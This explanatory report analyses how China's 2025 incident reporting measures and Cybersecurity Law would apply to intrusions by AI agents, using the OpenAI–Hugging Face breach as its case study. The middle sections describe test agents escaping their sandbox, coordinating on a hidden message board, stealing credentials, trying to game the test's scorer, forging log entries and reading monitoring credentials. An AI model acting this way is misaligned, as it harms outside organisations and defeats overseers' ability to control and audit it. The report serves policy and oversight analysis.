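# How China's cybersecurity incident reporting rules would apply to intrusions caused by AI agents

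## How incident reporting rules work and what an agent-caused intrusion is

China requires organisations that run computer networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities quickly. This duty dates from a time when the likely cause was a hacker or a faulty server. AI agents can now operate other software without a person directing each step, which raises the question of whether anyone must report a break-in that an agent carries out on its own, and how quickly. The incident reporting measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued in September 2025 (the "2025 Measures") contain no separate provisions for AI agents, so the answer depends on how well their general wording covers such a break-in.

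Governments want incident reports mainly to limit damage. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), a set of answers to journalists, an official gave three reasons for the 2025 Measures: early reports help the authorities deal with an incident before the harm spreads; the Cybersecurity Law already required operators to report but left the details to other texts; and the United States, the European Union, Australia and India had similar duties. The first reason explains the order in which officials want the facts. Woo and Chen (2026), in *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, note that an operator short of time may begin with the affected system, the harm and the response, and send its analysis of the cause later. The first report of an intrusion by an AI agent could therefore omit the cause, which is what outsiders would most like to know.

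### AI agents and three kinds of event

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or other software. It runs commands, reads the results and chooses the next step itself, whereas a chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can therefore reach a computer system that nobody directed it to access.

China has been slow to settle on a term and a definition for AI agents. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, notes in its *Lexicon* that official and academic texts use both 智能体 ("intelligent entity") and 智能代理 ("intelligent agent"), sometimes adding the English word for clarity. According to *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (Tang, 2026), three government departments included an official definition in a joint guideline in May 2026.

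People use the phrase "AI cyberattack" for several things. In one case, a criminal tells an agent to break into a company's payroll system, and the agent gets in by finding a weak password. The agent is a tool here, because a person chose the target. It is also a tool when an outsider hijacks someone else's agent by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads, because a person still decided on the break-in.

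An agent-caused intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system by an AI agent that no person told to break in. The agent may have a harmless task, such as collecting data or passing a test, and enter somebody else's system while carrying it out. In July 2026, agents that the US developer OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in this way. An intrusion still counts as agent-caused if the agent had permission to attack a different machine. For example, a security team may tell an agent to attack a practice server, and the agent may go on to enter an outside network without being told to.

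Some misbehaviour never leaves the developer's own systems. An agent under test might read the answer key, switch off a log or use computing power without permission. No outside organisation is harmed, and outsiders may well never learn of it.

These distinctions are much less clear in practice to a victim operator, meaning the organisation whose network or data the agent entered or harmed. An intrusion that a criminal ordered and one that nobody ordered can look identical from inside the network, with the same stolen password and the same odd traffic. The agent's instructions and its record of steps would distinguish them, but whoever ran the agent usually holds that evidence.

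China's report form would not separate them either. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide that a Beijing law firm prepared for Japan's trade promotion agency, reproduces the form, which lists nine incident types: malicious programs, cyberattacks, data security, equipment failure, operations in breach of rules, latent security risks, abnormal incidents, force majeure and "other". A victim would probably tick "cyberattack" whether or not a person was directing the agent. A developer reporting its own agent could argue for "operations in breach of rules", or fall back on "other".

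### The four tests in a reporting rule

Any incident reporting rule must specify who has to report, what counts as an incident, how severe it must be, and the deadline and recipient for the report. An event must meet the first three criteria before anyone has to report it.

The duty to report an incident normally falls on whoever controls the network, regardless of who is to blame. Under the 2025 Measures, translated into English in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, network operators must report. An operator is the owner or manager of a network, or a provider of network services. The Measures apply to operators that build or run networks in China or provide services through networks there. Woo and Chen note that the Cybersecurity Law defines a network as almost any system of computers that handles information, so companies in most industries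 are likely to qualify. An agent-caused intrusion involves at least two parties that might have to report, the developer that built and ran the agent and the victim operator. One country's rule may not cover both, and it may well cover only one if they are in different countries.

The 2025 Measures define an incident by its cause and its effect. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the causes include human factors, network attacks, vulnerabilities, defects or failures in hardware and software, and force majeure. The list is open-ended, which makes it easier to cover an AI agent, which is neither a person nor, in the ordinary sense, a malfunction. The effect requirement is harder to meet because the event must harm networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and must also have a negative impact on the state, society or the economy.

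Other Chinese rules define incidents differently. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has a trial emergency plan, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, for data security incidents in its sectors. Under the plan, an incident occurs when data is tampered with, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used, and this harms national security, the public interest or the lawful rights of a person or organisation. If an agent copied one customer's confidential file and disturbed nothing else, the harm to that customer's rights could be enough to qualify under the plan. Under the 2025 Measures, the copying would qualify only if it harmed the state, society or the economy.

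Reporting rules use severity to filter out minor events, such as blocked login attempts. Chinese rules sort incidents into four levels (especially major, major, relatively major and general) by measures such as how long a service was down, how many people's data leaked and how much money the victim lost. These measures cover the harm done but leave out how surprising the cause was and what it suggests about the next incident. An intrusion in which an agent defeats strong defences, looks around and leaves without damaging anything could therefore rank below an unskilled attack that takes down a hospital's booking system.

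The last test determines when a report is due and who receives it. The deadline runs from an event that the rule names, such as discovery of the incident or a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The choice of event matters for agents because a developer's logs may hold a full record of an intrusion for days before any employee reads them, and a deadline that runs from discovery would not start until then. Under the 2025 Measures, operators report to different authorities depending on what kind of network they run.

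### The Chinese authorities

The National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国网络安全法* (2016), the original text of the Cybersecurity Law, made the CAC, the national cyberspace authority, responsible for coordinating cybersecurity work. The CAC's provincial counterparts coordinate incident reporting in their own provinces, and most private companies would report to one of them.

Operators of critical information infrastructure, the networks the authorities have designated as vital to security, the economy or public life, report incidents to their sector's regulator and to the police, which the Ministry of Public Security runs. Any operator that suspects a crime must also go to the police, but this rule is hard to apply when no person ordered the break-in.

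In DigiChina's *Translation* (2020), Graham Webster and Paul Triolo described years of wrangling between the ministry and the CAC. The ministry already ran a scheme that grades networks by sensitivity when the Cybersecurity Law created a parallel system for critical infrastructure under the CAC's oversight. By 2020, in their reading, the ministry had largely won control of critical infrastructure protection. Their account is six years old and should not be taken to describe the present balance, but it helps explain why operators of the most sensitive networks report to the police while ordinary companies report to a cyberspace office.

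MIIT oversees telecommunications, the internet industry and manufacturing, and handles data security incidents in those sectors under its own emergency plan. A telecoms company could therefore face two sets of definitions for one intrusion.

The National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT) is the technical emergency centre. In its 2009 *互联网网络安全信息通报实施办法*, MIIT gave CNCERT the job of collecting, analysing and publishing internet security information from the telecoms industry. The CAC's national reporting website and mailbox now use CNCERT's internet domain.

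TC260, the national cybersecurity standardisation committee, writes technical standards and shorter practice guides. It does not receive incident reports, but regulators borrow from its documents.

### Which Chinese texts bind

Much of what these bodies publish creates no legal duty. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks legal instruments. Only the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and its Standing Committee make laws. Regulations of the State Council, the national cabinet, rank below laws, and the rules of individual departments rank below those regulations. Under Article 91, a departmental rule may not add to the obligations of citizens or organisations without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order.

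| Kind of text | Issued by | Example | Does it bind a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law | Yes |
| State Council regulation | State Council, by an order that the premier signs | Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations | Yes |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or agency, by an order that its head signs | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Yes, within the limits of higher law |
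| Normative document that implements a law | A ministry or agency, without a signed order | The 2025 Measures, on the classification discussed below | Through the law behind it |
| Policy opinions | One or more departments | The May 2026 guideline on AI agents | Not by themselves |
| Recommended national standard | National standards authorities | GB/T 20986-2023, on grading incidents | Only where a binding text or a contract adopts it |
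| Practice guide | TC260 | Guides on personal information audits (May 2025) | Not by itself |

The title of a Chinese legal text is a poor guide to its rank. The Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014) notes that both State Council regulations and departmental rules may be called "measures". The reliable sign of rank is the signed order issuing the text. A text without one is probably a normative document. According to the guide, normative documents should not have the force of law because the Legislation Law does not govern how departments issue them. The guide predates two revisions of that law, but the current version still requires a signed order for departmental rules.

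CAICT's *互联网法治研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a survey by a research academy under MIIT, sorts the year's internet legislation by rank. Each departmental rule in its table has an order number. The 2025 Measures have none, and CAICT lists them as a normative document. It classes the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, despite the similar name, as a departmental rule. The table matches the test that the Library of Congress recommends, though it is not a court ruling.

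Companies cannot ignore the 2025 Measures, because what is now Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to report incidents "in accordance with" the applicable provisions, and the Measures supply those provisions. JETRO treats the Measures as a subordinate text that supplements the law. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) similarly says that they standardise procedure without creating new substantive obligations, and that the penalties come from the Cybersecurity Law and the two main data laws.

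The Measures' legal rank could still matter in edge cases such as agent-caused intrusions. If a departmental rule cannot add duties without support from a higher authority, a lower-ranking document can hardly do so. An argument that the Measures cover a novel event is therefore safer when the event also fits the wording of the law.

High rank does not guarantee that a provision imposes a duty either. The National People's Congress's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025) has the highest rank in the table, and the amendment added the law's first explicit reference to AI. But the law firm Covington & Burling, on its blog Inside Privacy, found no implementing mechanism in the new article, and JETRO reads it as a statement of principle that imposes no direct legal obligation on companies.

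Policy opinions set direction for officials and often foreshadow later rules. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes the May 2026 guideline as a way to foster the orderly growth of agents under the national "AI plus" programme. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* is the same kind of document. The CAC co-issued it under its other name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Such texts can be mistaken for binding rules because of their wording. The Ministry of Public Security's 2020 guiding opinions, for example, state what network operators "shall" do on nearly every page.

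A recommended standard can take on legal force when regulators use it in their rules. National standards marked GB/T are recommended, while those marked GB, such as the standard on labelling AI-generated content, are mandatory. GB/T 20986-2023, on classifying and grading incidents, is therefore not binding in itself. But the CAC drew on it for the grading guide annexed to the 2025 Measures, so its scheme now helps determine which incidents operators must report. TC260's practice guides have even less legal weight. Han Kun's *新法规目录* (2025), a law firm's monthly list of new rules, includes two that the committee issued on a single day in May 2025, each by simple notice. A practice guide on AI agents could influence what regulators regard as reasonable precautions, but it could not by itself require a developer to report an intrusion.

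## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best-documented intrusion caused by AI agents so far, because the victim, the developer and a group of outside researchers each published an account.

Hugging Face, the victim, published the first account on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion by an AI agent system that the company could not trace to anyone. OpenAI (2026) named its own models as the source on 21 July. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI added a chronology that times many events to the minute. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), came out the same day and described what the agents had done and why. Two of the three investigators work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works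 at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but OpenAI restricted them to events between 26 June and 13 July and could remove non-public information from their text. OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were out of scope. Outsiders have therefore checked much of what the agents did, but the dates on which OpenAI noticed and reacted come mainly from OpenAI.

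### The test and the early warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent's instructions were to attack one practice program through one specified flaw, and Hugging Face was not a permitted target.

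OpenAI's chronology begins on 20 April, months before the intrusion, when agents first wrote a file to an internal server that supplied them with software packages. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on that server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access at around that time.

On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents' traffic caused a server outage on 4 July. Responders found the compromise on 5 July and took the server offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

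These warnings make it harder to say when a deadline that runs from discovery would start. OpenAI's staff had seen agents break out of their limits at least three times before the intrusion began. But as far as the company's account shows, staff understood those episodes as problems inside OpenAI, and nobody yet knew of an outside victim. OpenAI has since conceded that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

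### From first access to public disclosure

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. The next day they took over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Early on 11 July, a Saturday, they extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on it. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

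Most of the agents then stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process ended the agents' runs but could not establish what it was. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises a later timeline from Hugging Face, which dates the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July. By that timeline, the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the part inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half. The two companies' timelines also differ by some hours on when the agents took control of the outside sandbox.

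| Event | Date in 2026 | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt test environment | 8 July, 00:06 UTC | OpenAI |
| Agents enter another organisation's sandbox | 9 July | OpenAI, Dubach |
| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July, 04:38 UTC | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face detects the intrusion | "Earlier this week", as of 16 July; no exact date given | Hugging Face |
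| Hugging Face cuts off access | 13 July | Dubach |
| Hugging Face reports to law enforcement | By 16 July; no exact date given | Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face informs the public | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI receives the alert that starts its investigation | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | OpenAI |
| OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | 20 July | OpenAI |
| OpenAI informs the public | 21 July | OpenAI |
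| OpenAI notifies a public authority | No such notice in its chronology | OpenAI |

OpenAI notified Hugging Face, the victim, nine days after the agents first extracted data. It had already contacted Hugging Face as a customer, after reading the company's disclosure, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI dates this earlier contact to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

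OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and had found the address of an OpenAI server while investigating.

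According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed later against OpenAI, the company claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. OpenAI's own chronology puts an internal alert a day before that exchange. The two accounts can be reconciled if OpenAI learned from the alert that its agents were misbehaving and from Hugging Face's reply who had been harmed. A regulator applying a deadline would still have to decide whether the alert or the reply counts as discovery.

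By 16 July, Hugging Face had concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, but it did not know which model powered the system and consistently referred to an "attacker". In a report to the authorities that week, it could have named an AI agent as the means, but it could not have said that nobody had ordered the break-in.

### What the agents accessed

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging system. They took a private 731-megabyte file from one user's account.

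Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and its published software was clean. OpenAI's statement that the incident had no impact on customer data refers to OpenAI's customers, not Hugging Face's.

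In an update of 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. Modal said its own platform had not been compromised.

The agents gained very broad access but caused fairly little visible damage. In its disclosure, Hugging Face reported no outage and gave no figure for its losses. Severity scales such as China's are based largely on outages and losses.

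### How many agents took part, and why

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board on the internal server, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

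OpenAI first said that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers. The researchers, who read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and many agents given such tasks looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they did not submit them because they had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had cheated.

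OpenAI was not using such a scorer. The agents could have submitted their answers and passed, so the intrusion was unnecessary even for their own goal.

None of the accounts describes a human instructing the agents to attack Hugging Face. In their reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because it might help the group. Many were following assignments from other agents, which they may have taken for instructions. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain the behaviour, but the investigation did not cover training.

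By contrast, people directed the agents in two earlier campaigns. The AI developer Anthropic disclosed the first in November 2025. A group linked to China used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to scout and break into about 30 targets, according to *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a wiki page that compares the two campaigns. In the second, a single operator used two AI systems against nine Mexican government bodies over about seven weeks. Neither was therefore an agent-caused intrusion, and an investigator could look for a culprit and an ordinary criminal motive.

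### The separate event of 19 July

OpenAI found the Hugging Face intrusion through an alert about a different event inside its own research computers. On 19 July, agents in a sandbox exploited a recently published software flaw to take control of the machine running it, then moved to connected systems. In a separate run, agents built on another unreleased model found key material that the earlier intruders had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package server.

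From there, the agents gained control of a larger group of OpenAI's machines. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and changed network settings, which may have exposed a small part of the research environment to the internet. OpenAI states that this activity played no part in the Hugging Face compromise.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Most of the serious steps in the intrusion happened between those times. One agent completed its assigned exercise at 17:34.

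OpenAI was both the developer and the victim operator on 19 July, and its report identifies no outside organisation that was harmed. OpenAI said it included the episode for completeness and because it had triggered the response. Without the link to Hugging Face, the public might never have heard of the episode.

### California's lawsuit

Public authorities became involved mostly after OpenAI's disclosure. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that California's emergency services office thought the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's AI law.

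California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, neither of which is an incident reporting law. Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

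According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, investigators with the power to demand documents learned of about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily.

The complaint sets out one side's allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

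### What one case can show about future ones

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that agents can break into an outside company without anyone telling them to, and that the victim can notice days before the developer does. A single incident doesn't show how often this happens. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. These counts mix events of very different severity, and nobody has published the number of agent runs needed to calculate a rate.

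The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, removed safeguards, given many of them impossible tasks and trained the main model for persistence. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. However, agents can attempt intrusions outside hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent with a spreadsheet to complete could not open the linked files and tried, unsuccessfully, to break through the package server to get them.

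Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. It used AI to detect the intrusion, then ran an AI model on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A small manufacturer or a local hospital would probably have noticed the intrusion later and understood less about it, and the case might never have become public.

Future investigators may also have poorer evidence. The agents developed a way to make their logs show one command while they ran another, and Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in about 7% of the records they examined. All of these entries were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

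## China's Cybersecurity Law and the 2025 incident reporting measures

A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position would look first to the Cybersecurity Law, which has required network operators to report incidents since it took effect in 2017. The duty was in Article 25 until 1 January 2026, when, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the law's first amendments came into force. It is now in Article 27. The CAC's answers to journalists and much of the law firm commentary on the 2025 Measures predate the change and use the old number.

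The article's pre-amendment text appears in the Beijing police's *违反《中华人民共和国网络安全法》处罚裁量基准*, a scale for setting fines. Under the article, operators must keep an emergency plan and deal promptly with vulnerabilities, viruses, attacks and intrusions. When an event endangers cybersecurity, they must activate the plan, take remedial measures and report to the competent authorities as the applicable provisions require. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, a law firm's summary, finds that the amendments left operators' obligations unchanged and focused on penalties, so older readings of the duty still hold.

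The 2025 Measures add a deadline, a named recipient and a minimum level of severity, all of which Article 27 lacks. The CAC released a draft on 8 December 2023 and took comments until 7 January 2024, according to CMS's *China issues draft Provisions on Reporting Network Security Incidents*. It issued the final text on 11 September 2025, changing some of the draft's figures.

### Who reports, and what counts as an incident

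The Measures apply equally to foreign and Chinese network operators. Incidents that involve state secrets follow separate rules. A company that pays a contractor to run or protect its systems remains primarily responsible for reporting incidents, according to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025). The contractor only has to tell the company what it has found and help complete the report.

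Article 5 requires operators to secure this help "through contracts or other means", in the translation by Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). The Measures don't specify how many hours a contractor has to give notice, and their penalties fall on operators and the people responsible, so a company that wants quick notice has to negotiate a deadline itself. A developer whose agent maintains a company's servers could owe that company notice under such a clause, but one whose agent breaks in from outside will often have no contract with the victim.

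China Law Library's translation defines an incident as "any event or occurrence resulting in harm to networks, information systems, or data" with wider adverse effects. The possible causes include attacks, hardware failures and force majeure. Hardware failures and force majeure can occur without anyone intending harm, so the definition cannot depend on intent. If an AI agent wrecks an operator's database, the operator does not need to find out whether a person ordered the damage before treating it as an incident.

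The definition requires harm, so an agent that tries a thousand passwords without success has not caused an incident. The annex on severity treats stolen data as a form of harm, so an agent can cause an incident by copying files, even if it leaves the originals untouched. CMS reads the rest of the definition as requiring damage to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest, and concludes that personal matters such as online fraud need not be reported.

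The official report form lists "latent security risks" as an incident type, although a risk that has not yet harmed anything does not meet the definition of an incident. The form is presumably broader because the CAC also accepts voluntary reports.

### The severity thresholds

An operator grades the incident against the annex to the Measures, and meeting any one condition is generally enough to reach a level. The main figures below follow Morgan Lewis's translation of the final annex, in which each threshold includes the number itself, so a leak affecting exactly one million people meets the one-million threshold.

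| Measure | Relatively major | Major | Especially major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaked | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | CNY 5 million | CNY 20 million | CNY 100 million |
| Disruption of essential services such as water, power, transport, medical care or shopping | 100,000 people, or 30% of a prefecture-level area | 50% of a prefecture-level area, or a number of people that is in doubt (see below) | 10 million people, or 50% of a province |
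| Critical information infrastructure stops entirely | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Its main functions stop | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Illegal content on the home page of a hacked website | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Views of that content | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

Morgan Lewis puts the threshold for a major incident at 10 million people without essential services, the same as for an especially major one. That is probably a mistake, because any incident on that scale would already count as especially major. One million would fit the steps between levels elsewhere in the annex.

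JETRO also gives longer outage thresholds for critical information infrastructure at the relatively major level, with 30 minutes for a full stoppage and two hours for a stoppage of the main functions. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm's guide to the Measures, gives 10 and 30 minutes, as Morgan Lewis does. An operator whose outage is close to these thresholds would be wise to use the shorter ones.

Figures from the 2023 draft are unreliable for the rules now in force. The CAC's draft *网络安全事件分级指南* classed an incident as especially major if it affected the work and daily lives of 30% of one province's population. The final annex raised that share to 50%.

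The CAC's numerical thresholds are examples, so they don't cover every case. Each level also has a general clause for other incidents that seriously threaten national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. Another condition covers the theft of "important data", the official category for data that matters to national security or the wider economy. This condition has no minimum quantity, but the theft must threaten national security and social stability. An agent that took a single file of this kind could therefore cause a relatively major incident without interrupting any service.

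The thresholds are high for most companies. In its guide, JETRO expects that Japanese companies in China will rarely reach the relatively major level, because they hold limited amounts of important data and personal information. The exception is hacked websites, for which the thresholds are low. If an agent gained control of a company's home page and posted illegal content there, the incident could pass the threshold in half an hour, or sooner if 10,000 people saw the content.

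Financial loss is harder to judge early on, because few companies would know the total on the first day. The annex also counts only direct losses and does not define them, so it is unclear whether the cost of hiring outside investigators or rebuilding clean servers would count towards the CNY 5 million threshold. Those are among the main costs of an intrusion that spreads widely but does little damage.

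### Deadlines and recipients

The deadline depends mainly on what kind of system or organisation is involved. A more severe incident does not shorten the operator's own deadline, but it obliges the authority that receives the report to pass it up quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China set out the routes in its answers to journalists:

| Who or what is involved | Operator reports to | Operator's deadline | Onward report if the incident is major or especially major |
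|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | The sector's protection department and the police | 1 hour | The protection department tells the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central Party and state bodies and their directly affiliated units | The body's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | That office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
| All other network operators | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | The provincial office tells the CAC within 1 hour and informs other departments at its level |

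A protection department is the authority in charge of critical information infrastructure in a sector. Each figure is a maximum, and operators should report sooner if they can. If everyone used all the time allowed, the national CAC would learn of a major incident five hours after an ordinary company learned of it, or an hour and a half after an operator of critical information infrastructure did.

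The measures set no deadline for provincial offices to forward reports of relatively major incidents, so an office could hold a report for some time before anyone in Beijing saw it. This matters for unusual causes such as AI agents, because officials in one province may see only a single intrusion by an agent while officials in other provinces handle similar ones.

The 30-minute limit for reporting the worst incidents applies to the protection department and starts when it receives the operator's report. China Law Library's translation of Article 4 also places the limit on the receiving agency. A power company whose control systems failed completely would have one hour to report. Daily Security Review's *China Tightens Cyber Rules, Forcing One-Hour Reporting for Major Incidents*, Briefly's *China* (a news aggregator's summary) and JETRO's table of deadlines mistakenly apply the 30-minute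 limit to operators.

The operator's reporting time starts when it becomes aware of the incident, according to DLA Piper, while Woo and Chen count from detection. A note on the official form, as JETRO translates it, instead suggests that the operator has four hours from when the incident occurs. That is unlikely to be right, since an intrusion can go unnoticed for a week. The Measures do not define awareness, so it is unclear whether an automated alert is enough or whether an employee has to read it, and how senior that employee must be.

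In China Law Library's translation, the measures require operators to grade an incident "upon becoming aware" of it. On that wording, time spent grading counts toward the four hours, and an operator cannot wait for a final loss figure before the four hours begin. The form allows for some uncertainty by including a box for "other" alongside the four levels. It also asks the operator to cite the annex clause that supports its choice.

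Ordinary companies can report through the 12387 hotline, a website, a WeChat mini program, a WeChat account, email or fax. Some sectors have additional rules, and operators in them must satisfy their own regulator as well as the CAC. Woo and Chen give securities, futures and medical institutions as examples.

### What the report contains

Article 7 lists what an operator must report:

- its name and basic information about the affected system
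- the time, place, type and level of the incident, the harm so far, and the measures taken and their effect
- how the incident may develop and what further harm it may cause
- a preliminary analysis of the cause
- clues for tracing the source, such as possible attackers, the attack path and existing vulnerabilities
- planned measures and any request for help
- how the operator has preserved the scene
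- anything else the authorities should know

For a ransomware attack, the operator must also give the sum demanded, the method of payment and the date.

If an operator cannot establish in time the cause, the impact or how the incident is likely to develop, it may report only the first two items and supply the rest later. The second item includes the incident type, so the operator has to choose a type before it has analysed the cause. It can later provide details that might correct that choice, including the attack path and the possible attackers.

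The sources disagree on how long an operator has to supply missing details after its first report. China Law Library's translation gives 24 hours and JETRO gives 72, while Woo and Chen, DLA Piper and Morgan Lewis mention only a duty to supplement the report promptly or later. The official form also sets the limit at 72 hours. Most likely, Article 7 contains no fixed limit and JETRO's figure comes from the form. None of the law firms supports the 24-hour figure, but an operator that met it would comply under every reading.

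The operator must also report important new developments and progress in the investigation as they arise. If the original incident was reportable and a developer told the operator days later that the developer's agents were responsible, the operator would have to report this too.

Within 30 days of finishing its response, the operator sends a full summary through the same channel, covering the cause, the emergency measures, the harm, who was responsible, the corrections made and the lessons learned. This report is the most likely to explain an agent's behaviour, because by then the victim may have compared evidence with the developer, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did. However, the Measures do not limit how long the response may last before the 30 days begin, and they give the victim no way to obtain the developer's logs.

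### Reports to the police and voluntary reports

Article 4 requires an operator that suspects a crime to tell the police promptly, but sets no deadline in hours. An operator that finds that passwords were stolen and files copied has grounds for suspicion, whether or not a person directed the intrusion. It does not have to prove that anyone committed an offence.

The police ask companies for more than the Measures do. In *公安网安部门公布多起不履行数据安全保护义务案* (2026), a notice that Xinhua carried on 31 October, the Ministry of Public Security's cyber police told companies to disconnect the network, preserve evidence and logs, and report to the local police at once after any data leak or system intrusion. They warned against late, missing or concealed reports and mentioned no severity threshold. This advice accompanies a set of enforcement cases and creates no duty by itself, but a company that followed only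 the CAC's thresholds could still fall short of what its local police expect.

Article 6 encourages, but does not require, organisations and individuals outside the affected company to report serious incidents. A security researcher who traced an intrusion to an AI agent could call the 12387 hotline, and so could a developer that discovered that its own agent was involved in one.

### Whether general incidents must be reported

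Lawyers disagree on whether operators have to report "general" incidents, the lowest level. The annex defines these as incidents that pose some threat to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest but fall short of "relatively major", the next level up. An intrusion in which an AI agent gains wide access but does little visible damage could easily be classified as general.

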